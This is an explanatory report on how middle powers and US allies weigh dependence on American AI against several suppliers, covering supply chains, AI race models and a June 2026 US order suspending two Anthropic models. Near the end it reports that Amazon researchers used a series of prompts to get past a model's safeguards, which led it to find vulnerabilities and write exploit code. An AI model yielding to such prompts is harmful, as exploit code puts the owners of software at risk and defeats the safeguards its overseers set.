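# How Middle Powers and US Allies Weigh American AI Dominance Against a Multipolar Order

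## Who the middle powers are and what they depend on

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually called frontier models, are based in the United States and China. Almost everyone else is a customer. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the US and China largely control the infrastructure that runs it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). A government elsewhere that wants good AI for its hospitals, army or tax office depends on a seller, so it has an interest in how many there are. A lone seller, together with the government that regulates it, can decide who buys and on what conditions. If there are two sellers, a customer refused by one can go to the other, provided the other's product is good enough.

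### One AI power, two or several

AI hegemony is an order in which one state, in practice the US, leads in AI and sets the terms on which others get access. Bipolarity means two leading AI powers, the US and China, each with its own followers. Multipolarity means more than two independent centres of AI capability.

The world of late 2026 is not multipolar in that sense. The US and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart of notable models that the writer Poleg updated in August. The number of notable models is spread a little more widely. South Korea's science ministry credits the US with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites these figures but judges that the Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones.

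Officials who call for a "multipolar" AI order often want only the freedom to choose between an American supplier and a Chinese one, and may not want to pay for a third. The Brookings paper, which is sympathetic to middle powers, is subtitled "Preserving choice between the United States and China". It sets them the goal of having enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

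### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have long used the term "middle power" without agreeing on its meaning. Writers on AI first used it for the most advanced economies outside the US and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) drops the wealth requirement because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in its sample. The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking affects how companies deploy models there. A jurisdiction meets the first condition if no developer headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026, a threshold taken from a 2025 California law on frontier AI.

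Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, defines middle powers as those that cannot compete with the US and China in the AI race but still aim to influence how the technology develops, at home and internationally. This definition is looser than the other test and includes countries left out of that one only because of how the researchers chose their sample. Saudi Arabia, for example, is on Chatham House's list of examples but is not among the twenty. The twenty are the European Union as a body, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom; India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia.

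The numerical test works poorly for countries near the threshold. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, both of which train and release general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues call the two countries boundary cases because outside estimates put both firms below the threshold. One large training run could move France out of the category, but France would still buy its chips from the same American company. It is more useful to combine the two definitions and define a middle power as a country with no leading frontier developer but with the market, money, industry or diplomatic weight to influence how others build or use AI.

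Dozens of these governments now have strategies for "sovereign AI", which Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the US and China.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

An AI service depends on what analysts call the "AI stack", which the Austrian institute oiip describes as the whole chain of resources and capabilities needed to develop, train, deploy and operate advanced AI. In a simple version, the layers are energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates where a firm has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in this chain, but only one of the 137 activities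 takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Having a firm's headquarters or its work in the country does not by itself give a government control.

American firms design nearly all the AI chips that matter. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's main alternative is Huawei. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and says that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

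Designing a chip and making one are separate businesses. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced manufacturing processes. According to Epoch AI, it also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. The fast memory beside the processor comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron.

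Three middle-power economies, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, hold chokepoints, parts of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can block others. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to keep any country from getting advanced chips. The Dutch probably could not use them this way freely, because US rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, as Brookings points out. Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Liu cites Japan's 2019 restriction on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, after which Seoul built up domestic producers to replace the Japanese ones. Brookings advises middle powers not to use such positions to apply pressure at all, arguing that this would invite the confrontation they are trying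 to avoid.

Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% by value of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. These firms cannot do without their Asian and European suppliers, which would struggle to replace the American orders.

Published figures for who holds the finished chips seem inconsistent because they count different things. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. A Taiwanese news report on it, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the figure for the latest half-year. An older Epoch AI snapshot covers large clusters of chips by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and a related estimate count chips by owner, regardless of location.

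| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by country where it ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Newly acquired AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | no separate figure |
| Performance of chip clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |

The top row leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. China has roughly 18% of AI chips by number, as 何 reports, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of those chips are weaker models. The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch's middle estimate is that these made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025, though its range for the number smuggled runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100-class chips.

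American allies host little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in June 2026, although South Korea makes much of the memory in the world's AI chips.

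Several middle powers hope to do better on energy. Chatham House thinks it could give them more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, since power supply may be the main bottleneck by 2030, and points to cheap fossil fuel in the Gulf and cool climates in Canada, Sweden and Finland. However, the financial model in *The Compute Coalition* finds that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Cheap power therefore helps a country much less than quick permits and grid connections. The US and the UAE rank highest in that model, and Germany, where projects take longest, ranks last.

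Chatham House describes most countries as almost entirely dependent on American providers for cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services account for close to two-thirds of a US cloud market that should reach $467 billion a year by 2028. Data centres on a country's own soil may still belong to foreign companies, and Liu notes that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain data on servers that US companies own in other countries.

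Middle powers have the most of their own to contribute in the last layer, applications, especially in factories and robotics. Brookings sees their best opening there, in hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where buyers care which country's law binds the supplier. Even so, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

### Three ways to get AI, and who can switch each one off

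A government can rent a closed model, run an open-weight one or train its own. Most do some of each.

Renting is the usual route and gives access to the best systems. The model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner, and the customer sends requests over the internet. The developer can end the service, and the developer's government can order it to. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Using a local data centre gives little protection against such an order, which applies to the developer wherever the servers are.

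An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and nobody can take the copy back. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on foreign closed ones, and Brookings recommends keeping open models as a fallback for when access to closed systems stops. But the developer can decline to publish the next version, and a chip exporter can make it hard to serve the current one to millions of people. If a government runs its copy on a rented American cloud, the cloud company can switch it off. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. How much a country gives up by using open-weight models depends on the "frontier premium", the gap in usefulness between the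 best models and cheap or open alternatives.

Training a model at home gives a country the most control over it, because the state or a domestic firm holds the parameters and decides what goes into them. But it is expensive, and the country then depends on foreign chips instead of a foreign model. Japan's Noetra project, which is building Japanese models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The US could hold up the chips for Noetra's next model, though it cannot turn off a finished one.

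### Speeches, signatures and purchases

Few governments have said how many AI powers they want. An American ally has little to gain from saying it hopes China's AI companies stay strong, and elected leaders don't want to say they are content to depend on Washington. Analysts have to infer governments' preferences from what officials say, what agreements they have signed, and what they have bought or built, and these often conflict.

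Speeches are weak evidence of how independent a country is in AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron called AI a question of sovereignty, and he later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". But France is building what Chatham House calls Europe's largest AI campus with Nvidia and MGX, a state-owned investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Written strategies have a similar problem. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references concerned four of their 137 elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored and national datasets. A third of the elements never came up. Liu and Turobov put policies that state a goal but no means of reaching it in a separate category, "aspire".

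Signing an agreement commits a government further, but often only slightly. Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, and the Chinese-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization, so neither signature on its own shows which side it prefers. Domestic rules can commit a government just as little. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law.

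Purchases cost money and tie a country down for years, so they are the hardest evidence of its preferences to fake, but they are easy to misread. A ministry that orders Nvidia chips may be happy with American leadership, or it may have found that nobody else could deliver chips as good. Choices reveal most when the government had a real alternative, for instance when it pays extra for a domestic cloud or turns down a free Chinese model.

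## Why a third country might want one AI leader or several

Inferring a government's preferences from its purchases requires knowing what it stood to gain from each option. A single AI leader might have time to make its models safe, and it might protect its allies and spare everyone the cost of incompatible systems. But third countries would lose the freedom to change suppliers.

### What a single leader could provide

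The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic case for a single leader in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabilizing country would have kept its market open to other countries' unsold goods, continued lending abroad and acted as lender of last resort in a panic. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a more self-interested leader, which sets rules that suit itself and pays for order because it gains most from it. Eventually the costs outgrow its resources and a faster-growing rival challenges it. Scholars call this line of thought hegemonic stability theory. It implies that smaller states do well under a strong leader, since they get an orderly world without paying much for it.

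The political scientist Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a leader can make smaller states pay for the order it supplies, and that a few large states acting together could supply it instead. The theory also fits AI unevenly. It works best for benefits that nobody can be excluded from, but a developer can deny anyone access to its model. Safety fits better, because if the leading lab avoids a catastrophe, countries with no AI industry avoid it too.

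Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled why a crowded race to build the first powerful AI could be dangerous. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

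Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team with safety level *s* that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected harm, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

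When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, because at that level the runner-up would gain nothing by taking fewer precautions to catch up. A leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely because it shrinks the average gap between the top two, which is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. This is the best formal support for the claim that a wide American lead would allow time for safety.

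When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster instead of raising it. In that case weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five still raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With *μ* at 6, where skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%.

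A bigger limitation for a foreign ministry is that the model's teams are developers, not countries. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American, and they would keep racing each other even if every Chinese lab closed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race between three labs. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison illustrates how strongly competition could matter and is not a forecast.

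In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

These results indirectly favour one leading country. A single government could impose a common rule on its labs by law, whereas two rival governments would need a treaty. But the leading government has to want the rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Outside pressure can be weak even when safety research is going well. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing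 remains an equilibrium when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can develop.

A wide lead may also make the country behind more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the runner-up does no harm because it never finishes first, but a real runner-up would still release its AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side tries to win, the other becomes more likely to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that at most one side can win and that it might not be the United States. They add that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace a world of formally equal states with a hierarchy. Third countries would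 then find it hard to refuse even a friendly winner.

For allies, protection is a more immediate reason to want an American lead. A government that expects AI-assisted attacks on its power grid wants the best defensive model and would rather it came from an ally. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes mainly about middle powers, compares a possible arrangement to how members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and NATO's nuclear allies receive sensitive technology under tight safeguards. Such protection lasts only while the protector is willing to provide it, and unwillingness was the American failing in Kindleberger's account. In 2026 Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its Mythos model, and less than two weeks later the June order cut them off.

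Following one leader is also cheaper, because a country that uses one supplier's cloud, models and tools does not need engineers to make American servers, Chinese hardware and European privacy software work together. However, several suppliers can share a standard, and governments can insist on interfaces and data formats that work across them. Without such requirements the saving tends to disappear, because staff learn one system, data builds up in one format, and eventually switching suppliers costs more than accepting a price rise.

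### What several suppliers protect against

Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives countries power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in mind. Trade strengthens a country directly by bringing in goods it needs, which he called the supply effect. It also lets the country threaten to stop trading, which he called the influence effect, and the threat is stronger when its partner would find the trade harder to replace. The same goods can be a small part of Germany's trade and most of Bulgaria's. Similarly, losing Chile as a customer would barely affect OpenAI, but a Chilean bank that had rebuilt its business around OpenAI's models would be hurt much more if it lost access to them.

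In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks in their theory of "weaponised interdependence". TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* explains that globalisation funnelled most cross-border activity through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT payment-messaging system, dollar clearing and the large cloud providers. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut users off (the "chokepoint effect"). A company that rents out a closed AI model can likewise monitor how it is used and cut users off.

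A second supplier weakens the chokepoint effect because no single government can then cut off everything. It does little to prevent surveillance and may make it worse, since two foreign powers can now watch. It also protects a country only at the points where the two supply chains are separate. If both model companies rely on Nvidia chips made by TSMC, a single disruption can cut off the chip supply of both.

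Others respond to Hirschman by proposing to make the dependence mutual. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, use the models so heavily that losing their business would be expensive for the companies, and buy shares in the companies once they are listed. These measures would give the companies more to lose financially from a cut-off, but the order may come from their government, which cares less about their revenue. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that governments increasingly treat deep interdependence as a vulnerability, after decades of expecting it to restrain rivals.

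The danger is clearest in war. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, uses the case to show that a private supplier can decide the outcome of a military operation, and that Ukraine had no standing to compel Musk. The case supports having a second supplier, but only if its equipment is already on board. It also weakens the case for relying on an ally's protection, since Ukraine was fighting with American support at the time. Similarly, Leicht argues in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that trade ties are enough while AI is mostly a civilian technology, but that a country may one day need near-frontier systems to fend off an attack when the states that have them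 won't share them.

Price is a less dramatic worry but affects far more users. Leicht's *The Delhi Gap* reports that middle powers distrust American claims that superintelligence is coming, partly because the companies making them charge a hefty premium for their best models. ORF Middle East (2026), a think tank, judges Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work at a fraction of what American labs charge for closed models. The Chinese models limit what American companies can charge, even to customers who would never use a Chinese model.

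### An illustration: how much a supplier can demand

Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI model is worth 100 to a country, counting all its benefits to hospitals, firms and the army. The best alternative, an open-weight model that the country can run itself, is worth 70 after its costs. The supplier of the best model can then demand up to 30 for it, counting both money and any concessions its government asks for, such as the repeal of a digital tax or a ban on Huawei equipment. If the demands total more than 30, the country does better running the open model itself.

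| Invented case | Value of best model | Value of best alternative | Most the supplier can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The gap widens | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| A second supplier offers a model worth 95 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Both suppliers demand exclusivity, and choosing the second costs 40 in lost chips and security ties | 100 | 70 | 30 |

When the gap widens, the country is no poorer, since at worst it now has 80 where it had 70. But the supplier can ask for more than twice as much, so a country can gain from a company's AI progress while losing its freedom of action to that company.

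The second supplier cuts the demand to 5 without selling anything. A country that keeps buying from American suppliers therefore has an interest in China's labs doing well.

Exclusivity can cancel that benefit. If the second supplier's model is worth 95 but taking it means losing 40 elsewhere, the offer is worth 55. The country's best alternative is then its open-weight model again, and the first supplier can ask for 30 as though the second did not exist. Without such penalties, exclusivity does less harm at first because the two suppliers bid against each other for the contract. It does more harm at renewal, because by then the country has built its systems around the winner and the alternative is worth less to it.

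The figure in the last column is a maximum. A country that makes something the supplier needs can bargain the figure down, and a supplier may demand less for fear of losing the customer later. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads, which gives Washington a reason to offer good terms now.

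The table leaves out safety, and including it would make a second frontier supplier look worse. That supplier brings the demand down from 30 to 5, but it also adds another competitor to the AI race, which increases the risk to every country. Good open-weight models some months behind the frontier would give customers much of the same bargaining power, although the labs that make them are often trying to catch up. Gan's model includes an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

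### Carnegie's four worlds

Whether a country should worry more about the frontier premium (the gap between 100 and 70 in the illustration) or about the race depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues, sorts the possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and the size of that premium.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
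|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The labs find ways to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, and US export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. The gap with China grows quickly. Washington can keep the best models for itself and has reason to, and the world divides into countries with them and countries without. A middle power may do best to secure a place in the AI supply chain, or some other tie, that makes the US reluctant to cut it off.

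Tiered Access keeps the large premium but slows progress. A country shut out of the best models falls behind gradually and has time to negotiate, so it makes sense to seek a written guarantee of a place in the upper tier. Proof that it can keep model weights and chips from leaking would help its case.

In Transform or Die, where progress is fast and the premium is small, almost anyone can get nearly the best AI, and it changes every few months. Who supplies it matters much less than how quickly ministries and firms can reorganise around it. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete in this contest, and even lead, by adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adopt for Advantage is the gentler version, in which AI spreads like earlier technologies and countries gain by applying cheap models in industries they already know well.

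The number of AI leaders matters to a customer mainly in the left-hand column, where frontier models have a large advantage over open ones and a second frontier supplier is very valuable. Where the advantage is small, a country can run an open model and ignore both superpowers. A country can be in both columns at once, depending on how it uses AI. Ordinary business software belongs on the right, by ORF's judgement, while cyber defence belongs on the left because Washington treated Mythos's hacking skills as worth withholding.

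Chokepoint World leaves middle powers with the least bargaining power, but it also gives the leader a wide margin, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model could let it take precautions. A government that fears catastrophe more than coercion might reasonably prefer this world if it trusted the leader to take those precautions.

Winter-Levy notes that the two variables are linked, since progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power may be fast and also favour whoever has the most of it. The world may also move from one scenario to another. He regards leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint as valuable in almost every scenario, and warns against waiting for certainty before investing. Taiwan had to invest in semiconductors in the early 1980s to hold the position it has now.

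### Choosing a strategy, or having one chosen

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four pathways for a government under either superpower: specialise, align, share and hedge.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It has to guess which part will matter in the 2030s and keep control of it. Chatham House now calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British lab DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss, though many at the time took it as a compliment to British AI. The think tank advises governments to concentrate on one or two areas and to give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers there.

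A country that aligns commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for access and security. Chatham House's example is the UAE, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project. Alignment is quick and gives a country access to the best systems, but it shuts the country out of the rival bloc's technology and leaves it exposed if that superpower's priorities change. A country can bargain best before it signs, while the other superpower can still make an offer. Chatham House recommends putting access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them into a bilateral agreement, and keeping enough engineers at home to manage a change of supplier.

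Countries can pool their money and rules, as the EU does, and some propose an AI version of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Pooling makes it harder to isolate any one member. It works best among governments that trust one another, but even with it, EU members still depend on American cloud companies. Brookings also wants middle powers to buy together, so that the market keeps more than one supplier.

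Hedging means combining American, Chinese, European and domestic products so that no supplier becomes irreplaceable. Chatham House thinks hedging suits technically strong countries such as Japan and Singapore. In the illustration, a hedger pays to raise the 70, whether or not it uses the alternative. American, Chinese and European suppliers may grow suspicious of a customer that buys from the others, particularly in defence.

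Leicht's account, published in July 2025 on the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, leaves middle powers less room to choose. Their options depend on what the US and China think winning the AI race means. If the superpowers see the prize as military, both tightly restrict access to their models, and every other country must find a patron and be useful and trustworthy to it. If they see the prize as economic, they sell as much as they can, and a country mainly needs a way to earn money. It might even play one superpower off against the other. In a strategy between these two, a superpower makes exclusive deals that trade access to AI for resources or manufacturing capacity and shut out its rival.

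Leicht thinks the hardest case for a middle power arises when the US restricts its models to protect its lead while China, unable to close the gap, gives its models away or sells them cheaply to win friends and market share. A government must then choose between expensive models near the frontier and cheap ones some way behind it. If it chooses the cheap ones and the restricted capabilities later turn out to matter for security, it may have lost its chance of getting them.

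Leicht has grown more pessimistic since. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded in June, he wanted countries to avoid a gradual, irreversible decline. As a fallback, he advised them to ask what would stay scarce if intelligence became abundant. Even then, the US would have more leverage, and a reason to rebuild its own industry and cut its partners out. He has also come to think that Europe could gain some leverage by combining its industrial data and know-how with American frontier models.

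The competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects that plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that tying European industry to American labs would lead to further capture. Which side is right depends on whether a German machine-tool maker could replace its American model with another one. If it could, its data gives it bargaining power. Otherwise, the partnership makes the alternative less valuable and lets the supplier demand more.

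Most of this advice assumes two superpowers. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that the AI market may become multipolar. Defence budgets are funding AI companies in Europe, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and governments are increasingly willing to pay more, or accept less mature products, to avoid foreign suppliers. If investors lose faith in frontier spending, which passed $300 billion in 2025 at the big American companies alone, attention could move to cheaper open models that smaller countries can afford. Chatham House admits that this is speculative, and computing power has recently become more concentrated in the United States.

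### Whom the public trusts

In the spring of 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

The public therefore had most confidence in their own governments and in the EU, which has many rules but no leading developer. Of the two countries that build the strongest models, more people trusted the United States than China, but well under half trusted either. Pew asked about regulation, however, and someone who would not trust Beijing to regulate AI may still be happy to use a free Chinese model. The interviews also took place more than a year before the June 2026 order, so the American figure does not reflect reactions to it.

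## The June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable and Mythos

The main argument for having several AI suppliers is that a single supplier may cut off its customers. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its two newest models. The order applied equally to allies and rivals.

### From Mythos Preview to the directive

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few organisations could use it to repair their own code through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, access was still limited to a small group of American companies, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*, and India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge "unprecedented".

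Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Anthropic extended access to 150 organisations around the world in early June, which is when the fifteen partner countries gained access. On 9 June the company launched two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking.

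The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a person familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

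### An export licence for a chatbot

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The letter to Anthropic instead used export controls, an older power that in AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

The order was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, which deals with allied governments, therefore had no formal vote on cutting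 them off.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter had two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is unrelated to users such as a hospital in Toronto. The law firm found no precedent for applying these grounds to all foreigners.

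It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Lyon who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the model's parameters stay on the provider's server. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

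For foreigners inside the United States, the letter used the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Fable users never see the model's parameters or code, so Anthropic releases nothing to them. The government's best answer is that access makes it possible to distill Fable by training another model on its outputs. But the same rules exempt object code, a program's machine-readable form, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

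Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

### Why nationality was so hard to check

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply, because the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Checking passports would have wrongly excluded lawful permanent residents, who are not foreign nationals under the legal definition. A French engineer in California could use Fable with a green card but not on a temporary visa.

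Many requests also come from software, such as sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, through an application programming interface (API). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned American firms that a foreign contractor who used such a tool might put them in breach without logging in to Claude. The labs had the same problem with their own foreign researchers. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argued that a general rule of this kind could make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them.

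This gave foreign customers some accidental protection, since Washington could not shut them out without shutting out Americans too. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the ban. If American companies learn to check nationality, or sell only to organisations on an approved list, the next cut-off could harm the United States much less.

### Why Washington acted

Officials cited security, and press reports traced the decision to Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get past Fable's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on 11 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them.

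Anthropic called this routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Chinese users could already get this particular capability at home, despite the order. The broader worry is easier to defend, since by Anthropic's own account only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable is the same model with safeguards.

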